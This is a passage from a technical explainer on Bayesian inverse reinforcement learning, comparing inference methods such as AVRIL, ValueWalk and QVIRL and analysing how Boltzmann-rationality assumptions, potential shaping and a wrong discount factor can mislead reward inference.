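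When the possible goals form a finite list, the observer can do all the planning in advance. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Michini and How, divides the observed actions into groups and explains each group by a subgoal, a single state with a positive reward. It allows only states that the agent visited as subgoals, so the number of planning problems is at most the number of different states in the record, however long the sampler runs. But this assumes that the agent eventually reaches all its subgoals. If an agent wastes its keys and never gets to its gem, the method couldn't identify the gem as its goal.

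Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, take optimal Q-values out of the likelihood altogether. Their observer also has records of other agents whose reward functions it already knows. To evaluate a reward function R, it takes the agents whose rewards were close to R and estimates how often they did something close to the observed action:

p(s,a | R) ≈ Σ K(d((s,a),(s_j,a_j))/h) K′(d(R,R_j)/h′) / Σ K′(d(R,R_j)/h′), summing over the known examples j.

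Here d is a distance, K and K′ are weights that fall as the distance grows, and h and h′ set how quickly they fall. This is a kernel density estimate. Mandyam and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and examples that cover the possible rewards well enough, the posterior concentrates on reward functions that lead to the same behaviour as the true one.

The approach needs agents with known goals, and it works poorly when many rewards are unknown. On a 5×5 grid with 25 unknown rewards, the posterior mean had the highest reward in the correct corner but incorrect values in some other cells. For a 10×10 grid, Mandyam and colleagues reduced the problem to two unknown weights, one for each of the agent's coordinates. They left the 2007 method out of their larger tests because it would have taken too long to run.

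### AVRIL

In complex environments, where only neural networks can estimate the Q-values, a single planning problem can take hours. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid repeating it with a method called AVRIL. It uses variational inference, which chooses a family of simple distributions q(R) and adjusts the parameters until q is as close as possible to the posterior. In AVRIL, q is a bell curve for each reward, and a neural network supplies its mean and variance. The usual objective to maximise would be

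E_q[log P(actions | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R)).

The first term is higher when the rewards explain the agent's actions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Computing the first term requires Q-values for every reward function possible under q. AVRIL replaces these with a single Q-network and adds a term, weighted by λ, that keeps the rewards implied by that network, Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), probable under q. The two networks are trained together in a single run, without solving any planning problems.

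Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to intensive-care records. AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilation and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods they tried. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so the accuracy figures measure how well AVRIL imitated the doctors, not how well it recovered their goals.

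AVRIL trades accurate uncertainty estimates for speed. Because it has only one Q-network, it can't represent uncertainty about the Q-values, which makes its posterior over rewards too narrow. On a 3×3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that the true rewards of the goal and of a dangerous cell were extremely improbable under AVRIL's posterior. The results also depend heavily on λ. In a similar grid, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that a λ of 0.5 made the posterior collapse almost to a point in eight of the nine states, while a λ of 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

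### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Getting from rewards to optimal Q-values requires planning, but getting from Q-values to rewards takes one line of arithmetic. Rearranging the equation that defines the optimal Q-value, with rewards now attached to state-action pairs, gives the inverse Bellman equation:

R(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q\*(s′,a′), summing over the next states s′ and taking the maximum over the actions a′.

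In the five-cell example with the goal in cell 5, stepping right from cell 3 has a Q-value of 0.9 and leads to cell 4, where the best Q-value is 1. The reward for the step is therefore 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Stepping right from cell 4 has a Q-value of 1 and ends the trip, so its reward is 1.

ValueWalk, a 2024 method by Bajgar and colleagues, proposes a set of Q-values instead of a set of rewards. It puts the Q-values directly into the likelihood, derives the rewards from the equation above, and uses them to evaluate the prior. A correction factor, the determinant of a matrix, accounts for the change of variables. The whole calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to take long steps to reward functions that are still probable. PolicyWalk takes short random steps, so its samples closely resemble each other. On a grid with nine states,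 Bajgar and colleagues collected a million samples with PolicyWalk and 1,000 with ValueWalk.

For a fair comparison, speed was measured as the time per effective sample, meaning the time needed to get as much information as one independent sample would give. A version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was also run.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
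|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk about 68 hours and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. The better sampling method gives roughly a 13-fold speed-up, and working with Q-values gives a further 24-fold. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' posteriors on the nine-state grid and found that they matched, so the speed-up didn't reduce accuracy there.

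ValueWalk is still slow on harder tasks. On three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took between 2 and 19 hours, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL, but it reached nearly expert performance from fewer demonstrations. 144 states is also far fewer than the roughly 100,000 in the maze with doors and gems. Even with three candidate gems, an observer has to solve three planning problems of that size, and value iteration can fail to finish in large domains of this kind.

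### Q-based variational IRL

The most recent method, QVIRL (*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, August 2026), combines AVRIL's speed with ValueWalk's change of variables. It fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the optimal Q-values, including their correlations, and uses the inverse Bellman equation to derive the distribution of rewards. That equation contains a maximum over Q-values. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't itself Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian that has approximately the same mean and variance.

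The main test of accuracy used 100 random 8×8 grids, with five demonstrations of at most five steps in each. If an observer's assumptions are correct and its calculations exact, its 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals did so 90% of the time and ValueWalk's 89%, but AVRIL's only 52%, even though AVRIL's λ was tuned on separate grids and it was given the environment's full dynamics. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies based on the mean reward scored 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL.

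QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. After training on 20 expert games each of the Atari titles Pong and Space Invaders, it averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior, averaged 20.0 and 740, and AVRIL averaged −5.2 and 658. QVIRL also assigned much higher probability than any other method tested to the expert's actions in games not used for training. However, these tests don't measure whether the inferred rewards match the games' scoring. The prior also required some manual design, including a measure of similarity between screen images with weights chosen separately for each game.

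### Choosing which demonstrations to request

The posterior represents the observer's remaining uncertainty about the reward, so it can guide the choice of what to ask for next. In active IRL, the observer picks a starting state and asks the expert for a demonstration from there. One rule is to pick the state with the highest expected information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the reward, averaged over the demonstrations the expert might give. In the gem maze, this would favour starting points from which agents with different goals take different routes. Another rule chooses the state based on the risk that the observer's current policy will do badly under the true reward.

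*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested the first rule on random grids, with up to 30 requests for five-step demonstrations. QVIRL learned almost as much per request as ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests, probably because its uncertainty estimates barely changed with new data. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, QVIRL did substantially better with either rule than with random requests.

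### Simulated experts that fit the model

The experts in all of these QVIRL experiments were programs that chose their actions by the Boltzmann formula, and QVIRL used the same β to infer their rewards. In the grids, its prior was also the bell curve that had generated the rewards. Good calibration under these conditions shows that QVIRL approximates the posterior well, but it isn't evidence that the Boltzmann model describes people or other real agents. If the model misdescribes an agent, a faster sampler still produces the wrong posterior.

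One additional experiment did give QVIRL the wrong β. It paired experts at four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, with observers that assumed each of the four values. With one demonstration, QVIRL predicted the best actions most accurately when it assumed the expert was less reliable than it was. With 15 demonstrations, the correct value mattered more, though underestimating β slightly still seemed safer than overestimating it. But every expert still made mistakes in the way the Boltzmann formula describes, and only the frequency of the mistakes differed from what the observer assumed.

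## How does the standard model misread an agent that plans with limited effort?

An agent can miss the best action because it slips while carrying out a good plan, or because the plan is bad. Boltzmann rationality describes only slips, each independent of the others. An agent that plans with limited effort is more likely to settle on a poor plan and then follow it faithfully, so one error produces a series of wrong actions.

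### One mistake or many

Suppose an agent holding one key stands six steps from a door. A yellow gem is just behind the door, and a blue gem is behind a second door further on. An agent that wants the blue gem should therefore first fetch a second key, which lies in the opposite direction. This agent wants the blue gem but overlooks the second door and walks six steps to the first one. If the Boltzmann model gives each wrong step a probability of 0.4, the six steps have a probability of 0.4^6, or about 0.004. A model in which agents overlook the second door 30% of the time and otherwise follow their plans gives the same six steps a probability of 0.3, about 73 times higher.

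*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the person only wants a short walk, the Boltzmann model predicts route B on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first. Laidlaw and Dragan prove that in the maximum-entropy version of the model, earlier actions don't change the prediction of the next one once the reward and the current state are known. The action-based version has the same property because it assumes a fixed policy.

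People tend to repeat themselves, so these predictions can be poor. Laidlaw and Dragan tested predictions of how people play Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They report that the Boltzmann model did no better than a random baseline in some environments.

### Turning back

The agent at the first door now notices its mistake and goes back for the second key. Most people watching would switch their guess to the blue gem within a step or two, because an agent that wanted the yellow gem would have no reason to turn back.

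The Boltzmann model takes much longer. Say each step towards the door has a probability of 0.6 if the goal is yellow and 0.4 if it is blue, and each step back has the reverse. With equal priors, the observer's belief in yellow is 92% when the agent reaches the door after six steps. It is still 88% after one step back and 77% after three, and it returns to 50% only after six, when the agent is back where it started. Each step back cancels one step out, because under the model the return is a series of unrelated slips by an agent that still wants yellow.

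If the observer assumes that agents follow plans, the decision to turn back provides most of the evidence. Suppose an agent that wants yellow turns back with probability 0.02, while one that wants blue and overlooked the second door always turns back. The observer's belief that the agent wants yellow then falls from 77% at the door to 6% after the first step back. The remaining steps add little because they are part of the same decision.

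Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show two cases like this in their maze, using Bayesian IRL with β = 5 and γ = 0.9. In one, the agent unlocks a door and then goes back for a second key needed for the blue gem, but Bayesian IRL keeps a high probability on yellow during the return. In the other, Bayesian IRL still favours yellow from step 19 to step 22, while the agent is walking back. Their algorithm, SIPS, infers goals by simulating agents that plan only part of the way ahead, and it switches to blue at step 20.

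Baker and colleagues found a similar lag in their 2009 experiments. In some animations the dot went around a wall, although a gap in the wall offered a shorter way to goal B, and then moved clearly towards B. Viewers switched to B after that one step. The version of the model with a single fixed goal, which is the closest to standard Bayesian IRL, still gave A a higher probability because of the earlier evidence against B.

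### Running out of keys

Some bad plans can't be undone. In another of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mazes, the agent wants the blue gem, ignores two keys it will need, and uses its only key on the first door in its way. After that, it can't reach any of the three gems.

Bayesian IRL then stops learning. If the only reward is 1 for getting the gem and the gem is out of reach, every action has a Q-value of 0, so the softmax makes all actions equally likely. This is true for every candidate goal, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior doesn't change, even if the agent spends the next hour pacing in front of the blue gem's second door. In this maze, the posterior kept favoring the red gem, which was the wrong one.

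The standard model also misreads the step that wastes the key. Suppose an agent could still reach the blue gem in 12 steps by the right route, which has a Q-value of 0.9^11, or 0.31. Spending the key now has a Q-value of 0. With β = 5 and only these two options, the mistake has a probability of 0.17 under the model if the goal is blue. If the goal is a yellow gem that needs no key, and both options are equally good, the probability is 0.5. The agent is opening a door on its way to the blue gem, but an observer who began with even odds lowers the probability of blue to 26%.

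*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* showed 18 people an agent that uses a key on the first door to the red gem instead of collecting the other two keys. As soon as it opened the door, the viewers became confident that it wanted the red gem, although they knew the agent would never reach it. At the same moment, however, the Boltzmann model's probability for red fell and its probability for yellow rose, because yellow was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key.

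That version of the model gave a penalty of 1 for each action instead of discounting a final reward. In principle, this makes dead ends worse, because an agent that can never reach its goal accumulates penalties forever, and the value of a dead end falls without limit as the planning horizon grows. With exact planning, the step into a dead end has a probability of zero under the true goal, so Bayes' rule permanently excludes that goal, which the softmax was meant to prevent.

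### Favouring the nearer goal

Discounting can also mislead the observer when the agent makes no mistake. For example, an agent that can step left or right has two gems to its right, one 2 steps away and the other 10. With γ = 0.9 and β = 5, as in the row of cells, the model gives a step right a probability of 0.70 if the agent wants the near gem and 0.59 if it wants the far one.

The agent should step right whichever gem it wants, so the step should give the observer no information about its goal. But under the model, the step is 1.19 times as probable if the agent wants the near gem as if it wants the far one, so the observer's belief in the near goal rises from 50% to 54%.

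The bias grows as the agent walks further. If the gems are 10 and 18 steps away and the agent takes eight steps right, the model's probability for the nearer one reaches 73%, even though those steps don't distinguish between the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found this effect in their first backtracking maze. The red gem became the most probable goal while the agent took its first steps to the right, because the model gave that move a higher probability under red than under the more distant goals. In the maze with the wasted key, the same effect had made red the most probable goal before the posterior stopped changing.

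This failure comes from the discounted reward rather than from the softmax. If each step costs 1 and there is no discounting, a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the agent's path whether the gem is near or far, so the probability of stepping right is the same under both goals. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calculates Q-values in this way, from the cost of the shortest plan. It puts the assumption that people tend to choose nearby goals in the prior, which is proportional to 1 divided by the cost of reaching the goal. The preference for near goals therefore counts once, instead of again at every step.

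### What changing β can and can't repair

A natural response is that the observer has chosen the wrong β. The example with gems 2 and 10 steps away shows what happens when β changes:

| β | Probability of a step right, near goal | Probability of a step right, far goal | Belief in the near goal after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 56% |
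| 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 54% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 51% |

The bias nearly disappears at both ends of the table, but neither value of β works well for inferring goals. At β = 1 the model treats the agent's moves as almost random, so each step gives little evidence about its goal. At β = 50 the model assigns very little probability to mistakes. If an agent that wants the near gem takes one step left by accident, the inferred probability that it wants the far gem rises from 50% to over 99%, because a left step is about 127 times as probable under the far goal.

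Changing β doesn't speed up the response to backtracking either. In the example with the two doors, raising the probability of a correct step from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the observer much more confident as the agent walks toward the yellow door. The agent still has to take six steps back before the odds are even, and after five of them the observer's belief in yellow is 90%, compared with 60% at the lower setting. Once no goal is reachable, β has no effect, since it multiplies Q-values of zero.

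More generally, the model makes the better action more probable for any positive β. With two actions, it never gives a wrong step a probability above 1/2, or six wrong steps in a row a probability above 1/64, so it can't represent an agent that reliably takes the wrong turn. The probabilities approach these limits only as β approaches zero, where actions carry no information about goals. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) adds parameters that let a person's suboptimality vary from state to state. But varying β alone would help only with an agent that is careful in some states and careless in others, because the better action would still be more probable in every state.

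Lowering β makes the model less overconfident, but a fitted β may be low because the model lacks the right explanation for the agent's behaviour rather than because the agent is unreliable. Baker and colleagues found that their fixed-goal model matched people's judgements best at β = 0.5, because it could explain detours only as noise. The versions that allowed a change of goal or a subgoal matched them best at β = 2.0 and β = 2.5 respectively.

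The best value of β also varies between tasks. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, the β that best fitted viewers' judgements was 0.125 in the maze and 2 in a task where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Each action reduced the reward by 1 in both tasks, so reward units don't explain the 16-fold difference. The maze value was the lowest one tried, so the best fit there may be lower still.

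### The case for the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model has only one parameter, works with any reward function, and needs no record of how a particular person tends to go wrong. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that models of this kind learn from limited data and tend to carry over to new environments better than models that imitate behaviour. An observer who knows only that an agent is fairly competent may have no good reason to prefer a specific theory of its mistakes.

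There is also a theoretical argument for the exponential form. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from conditions on how an agent should choose. The main one is independence of irrelevant alternatives: how much more often the agent picks action a than action b should depend only on the difference between their values, and not on what else is available. Write ψ(d) for the ratio of their probabilities when a is better by d. If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, the ratios multiply:

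ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

If better actions must also be more probable, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with a positive β, which is the softmax. A simpler rule, under which the agent takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, fails the condition. With two actions, this rule makes the better one 19 times as probable as the other, but adding a third action that beats both makes those two equally probable.

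Pitis offers the conditions as advice for designing agents, not as a description of people, and notes that independence fails when actions are similar or correlated. The full derivation also leads to soft Q-values, as the economists' derivation did, not the optimal Q-values in the 2007 formula.

A second argument is that the softmax is itself a model of limited effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) explains that earlier work by Ortega and Braun derived a Boltzmann policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has a limited budget, measured by β, for finding out which are best. This is a good reason to expect noisy choices from an agent that thinks only a little about each one. It is a weaker defence of Bayesian IRL, because the limit applies to comparing actions whose values already assume perfect planning afterwards,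 and an agent that overlooks the second door is mistaken about those values.

The best evidence for the model comes from research on inverse planning, which compares the model's inferences with people's. Baker and colleagues report that, in their first experiment, the version in which the agent can change its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with viewers' judgements, while the fixed-goal version had a correlation of 0.82. A crude rule based only on the agent's latest move reached 0.96, so a high correlation on this task isn't strong support for any detailed model of planning.

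Their third experiment is more convincing. Viewers saw a dot take one or more indirect paths and then predicted its route from a new starting point. A model that allowed for a subgoal correlated at 0.96 with the viewers' predictions, an extended version of the crude rule at 0.54, and the fixed-goal model at −0.03. The softmax worked very well once the observer considered the right kinds of goals.

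Later studies support the softmax over plan costs. Ying and colleagues gave people 18 written descriptions of a contestant looking for a trophy on an obstacle course with locked doors. Their model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.927. In one description, Alice walks four steps south, past a silver trophy three steps away and towards a bronze one five steps away, and people and the model concluded that she wanted the bronze. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), Chandra, Chen and colleagues asked 200 people to infer goals and past actions from a single snapshot of a small grid or a few stacked blocks. A softmax model predicted their answers well. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same rule, with estimated plan costs, to infer what other agents want and believe.

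These studies measure agreement with human observers, and mostly involve agents that act sensibly in small environments. Ying and colleagues defend the Boltzmann model only as a way to handle unsystematic departures from the best action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* tested the model on agents that make mistakes, and found that how well it did depended on how long a mistake lasted. When the agent in the maze took a few false steps and corrected itself, the Boltzmann model matched people's judgements slightly better than the full model of planning errors. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block-stacking task, probably because the agent needed only one or two actions to undo them.

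## How far can the inferred reward be from the true one?

An observer with the right behavioural model can still infer the wrong reward function. Suppose an agent chooses its actions by the Boltzmann formula, and the observer knows β, γ and the transitions and has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state. Many reward functions will fit this behaviour perfectly.

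### What perfect data leaves open

The simplest change that behaviour can't reveal is a constant shift, which adds the same number to every reward. It is a special case of potential shaping, which turns a reward function R into

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reward here may depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state and action. The potential Φ assigns any number to each state, except that a state that ends the task has a potential of 0. An agent that enters state s′ gains γΦ(s′) and pays Φ(s′) when it leaves. The payment comes one step later, so it counts for γ times as much and exactly cancels the gain. Over a whole path, only the potential of the first state is left, and every Q-value in a state changes by the same amount:

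Q′\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s).

In the softmax, the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the action probabilities stay the same in every state, for any β.

For example, take the row of five cells with the goal in cell 5 and γ = 0.9. Give cell 4 a potential of 1 and every other cell a potential of 0. Only three rewards matter:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
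|---|---|---|
| From cell 3 to cell 4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| From cell 4 to cell 5 | 1 | 0 |
| From cell 4 back to cell 3 | 0 | −1 |

In cell 4, the Q-value of stepping right falls from 1 to 0, and that of stepping left falls from 0.81 to −0.19. Stepping right is still better by 0.19, so the agent behaves exactly as before. But the shaped reward function looks like that of an agent that wants to reach cell 4 and doesn't care about cell 5.

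The original and shaped rewards have equal likelihoods for any record of behaviour, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. A Laplace prior with a scale of 1 makes the original about 2.5 times as probable as the shaped version, because its rewards have a smaller total size (1 instead of 1.9). A Gaussian prior gives more probability to rewards that are spread out. With a variance of 1, the most probable potential for cell 4 is about 0.36, which splits the reward between reaching cell 4 and reaching cell 5, and the observer would infer that split however long it watched.

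Redistributing reward across next states, while keeping each action's expected reward the same, also leaves behaviour unchanged. Suppose a lock opens 80% of the time and jams 20% of the time. An agent that gets a reward of 1 when the lock opens expects 0.8 from trying it. So does an agent that gets nothing when the lock opens and 4 when it jams. Q-values depend on rewards only through their expected value, so the two agents behave identically even though one wants the lock to open and the other wants it to jam.

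Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. This assumes β is known. If it isn't, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the observer can't learn the scale of the rewards either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, where behaviour determines the reward except for shaping and changes to the reward for events that never happen. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a related limit for agents whose change in behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update. From that change, an observer can infer how much more attractive one action has become than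 another, but not the absolute reward of either.

Restricting the possible rewards removes some of this ambiguity. In Ramachandran and Amir's original method, rewards depend only on the state, so shaping is possible only if, in each state, all available actions lead to the same expected potential. In a corridor where walking into an end wall leaves the agent in place, the potential must then be the same everywhere, so shaping can only add a constant to the reward. Economists and machine learning researchers also use normalisations, extra conditions that select one reward function from each equivalent set. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares the two traditions. A normalisation makes the answer unique, but it isn't evidence that the agent has that reward.

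The ambiguity does no harm if the observer uses the inferred reward in the same environment with the same discount factor. Shaping and redistribution never change which of two policies has the higher expected reward, so any of the equivalent reward functions leads to the same decisions.

Adding a potential to the rewards can do harm when something else changes, such as the discount factor γ. If cell 4 has a potential of 10 instead of 1, entering it gives a reward of 9, moving on to cell 5 gives −9, and stepping back gives −10. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is still to walk to cell 5. But a planner that uses these rewards with γ = 0.8 will pace between cells 3 and 4 forever, because the discounted penalty for stepping back no longer cancels the reward for entering. With the original rewards, it would still walk to cell 5.

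*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a similar example in which the transitions change. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to move right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right. Another could give −1 for a straight move right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for moves to the left, the agent behaves the same way under both, so observing it can't reveal which one it has. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first rewards the agent for going right and the second for going left.

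### What other environments can add

Watching the same agent in a second environment can separate reward functions that fit its behaviour equally well in the first. In the lock example, let x be the reward when the lock opens and y the reward when it jams. The agent's choices at the first lock show only that 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8. If its choices at another lock, which jams half the time, show that 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0.

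The same idea works for shaping when rewards depend on the state and action but not on the next state. The shaping term then contains the expected potential of the next state, which depends on the transitions, so a term that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment will usually affect it in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust report that under a weaker condition, linear independence of the environments' transition matrices, the inferred reward transfers even when the observer can't identify it fully.

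How far the inferred reward can be from the true one depends partly on the environment in which it is learned. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a pair of environments where a reward learned in the first works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

Villin and colleagues measured the benefit of using several environments on random decision processes with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each inferred reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss of value. This loss averaged 0.18 when the demonstrations came from a single environment and 0.03 when they came from ten environments in turn. Copying the expert's actions from a single environment gave a loss of 0.15, slightly less than learning a reward there. The usual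 argument that rewards transfer better than copied behaviour is therefore unreliable when all the evidence comes from one environment.

Their main method chooses each environment by how much it should reveal about the reward. When ten environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, this did only slightly better than taking them in turn. When some were much more distinctive than others, choosing this way from the start reduced the loss from 0.20 to 0.13. In a set of 100 random mazes, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking the mazes in turn achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. If the agent wanders at random in an open maze with no reachable goal, the observer learns that all the squares the agent can reach are equally rewarding.

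These experts chose actions by a softmax over soft Q-values, with a β that the observer knew. Observing other environments also helps only with the parts of the reward that those environments reveal. Villin and colleagues' bound on the loss in a new environment includes a term for the parts that none of the observed environments could reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce that term.

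### Two standards for a wrong model

Real agents don't follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far an agent can depart from it before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Their observer has unlimited data and chooses a reward function whose Boltzmann policy matches the observed behaviour. They consider two standards:

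- **Same optimal policies.** Whatever is best under the inferred reward is best under the true one, and vice versa.
- **Same ranking of all policies.** The two rewards also agree on which of any two imperfect policies is better. This matters to a helper that can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

If the agent takes every action with positive probability, inference with the Boltzmann model meets the first standard exactly when the agent's most probable actions in every state are the optimal ones. The observer's model always makes the action with the highest Q-value the most probable, so to match the behaviour, the inferred reward must give the highest Q-value to whatever the agent does most often. If that is the truly optimal action in every state, the inferred and true rewards have the same optimal policies.

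The exact probabilities don't matter for this standard. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 0, and the agent takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random among all three. The observer correctly identifies the best action, but it sees the other two equally often and concludes that they are equally good. If the best action became unavailable, a helper using this reward would have no reason to prefer the action worth 9 to the one worth 0.

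The second standard is much stricter. Boltzmann-based inference meets it only if the agent follows the Boltzmann formula and the observer is wrong about nothing except β. If the agent's β is 10 and the observer assumes it is 5, the inferred rewards are twice as large as the true ones, which doesn't affect the ranking. But this requires the observer to be free to rescale the rewards. If the observer is choosing from a short list of goals that all have a reward of 1, it can't rescale them, and a wrong β can distort the posterior.

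Skalse and Abate also prove that a model in which the agent always acts optimally tolerates no misspecification by either standard. The Boltzmann model is clearly better in this respect.

### Persistent planning errors

An agent that plans with limited effort can break even the first condition while planning well most of the time. Suppose the agent that wants the blue gem overlooks the second door on 30% of its trips, so it walks to the first door and uses its only key there. It still sets off from the starting square in the right direction 70% of the time. But it enters the squares on the way to the first door only after making this mistake, and there it nearly always takes the wrong step.

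Across all the trips, the most common action on those squares isn't the optimal one. To fit the behaviour, an observer who pools the trips has to infer a reward that makes the wrong steps worthwhile, perhaps by making the first door valuable in itself. More data only makes the observer more certain of this reward.

If the observer chooses from a short list of candidate goals, it can't invent a reward for reaching the first door. With enough data, it settles on the candidate that gives the observed actions the highest average log-probability. Suppose the model gives each step towards the first door a probability of 0.6 if the agent wants the yellow gem and 0.4 if it wants the blue one. The observer then mistakes an agent that wants blue for one that wants yellow if more than half of the agent's steps lead towards that door. If fewer than half do, the observer eventually identifies the right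 goal, even if the agent departs from the model. The list therefore protects the observer from small errors, but not from an agent whose mistakes look more like the pursuit of another goal.

### A wrong discount factor

An observer can also misjudge how much an agent discounts the future. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.8 can choose between a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 2 after five. The first is worth 0.8 to it and the second 2 × 0.8^5, or about 0.66, so it takes the first.

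The observer assumes that the agent is optimal and has γ = 0.95. If the later reward is r times the earlier one, the choice implies that

0.95 ≥ 0.95^5 × r, so r ≤ 1/0.95^4 ≈ 1.23.

The larger reward is actually worth twice the smaller one. A helper acting on the inferred reward, given time to fetch either three of the smaller rewards or two of the larger ones, would fetch the smaller ones. If each smaller reward is worth 1, its total would be 3 instead of 4.

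More observations don't correct the error. This agent will wait up to three extra steps for the larger reward, but not four. An observer who watches it make many such choices concludes that r lies between 1.17 and 1.23. A single value of r explains every choice, so the observer has no evidence that the assumed discount factor is wrong.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality doesn't help either. With β = 5, the agent takes the earlier reward about 67% of the time. An observer who knows β and the size of the earlier reward, but assumes γ = 0.95, would infer from this frequency that the later reward is about 1.04.

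In this example, a smaller mismatch causes a smaller error. An agent with γ = 0.94 would wait up to 11 extra steps, and the same observer would put r between 1.76 and 1.85. An agent with only one goal makes no trade-off between rewards that the observer could misread. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out that the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal when only one transition has a reward. In the gem maze, the shortest route to the chosen gem is best for any γ between 0 and 1, though a wrong γ still changes the probabilities the model assigns to mistakes.

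### How a tiny error can do great damage

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward may not rank policies in nearly the right way, even if the assumed discount factor and transitions are nearly right. In the 2023 paper, they had expected that it would.

Skalse and Abate measure how wrong a reward is with a distance called STARC. It removes the effects of shaping and redistribution from both reward functions, rescales what remains to length 1, and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards, which are at right angles after rescaling, are about 0.71 apart. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a given error only if the inferred reward is close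 to the true one for every possible true reward.

For discounting, they prove that if the assumed γ differs from the true one at all, the model can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because a large enough potential makes even a small difference change the planner's behaviour. In the row of cells, a potential of 10 in cell 4 made the planner pace back and forth when γ changed from 0.9 to 0.8. If γ changes only to 0.89, a potential of 25 has the same effect.

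The figure of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Two reward functions can make an agent with one discount factor behave identically but rank policies in nearly opposite orders under another discount factor. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases and infers the same reward. Because the two true rewards are almost 1 apart, the inferred reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. The same argument applies when the observer is wrong about transitions, even if the error affects only one action in one state.

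Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed action probabilities can be just as damaging. Suppose two actions have values of 0.01 and −0.01. With β = 1, the agent takes the first action 50.5% of the time. If the values were swapped, it would take the first action 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

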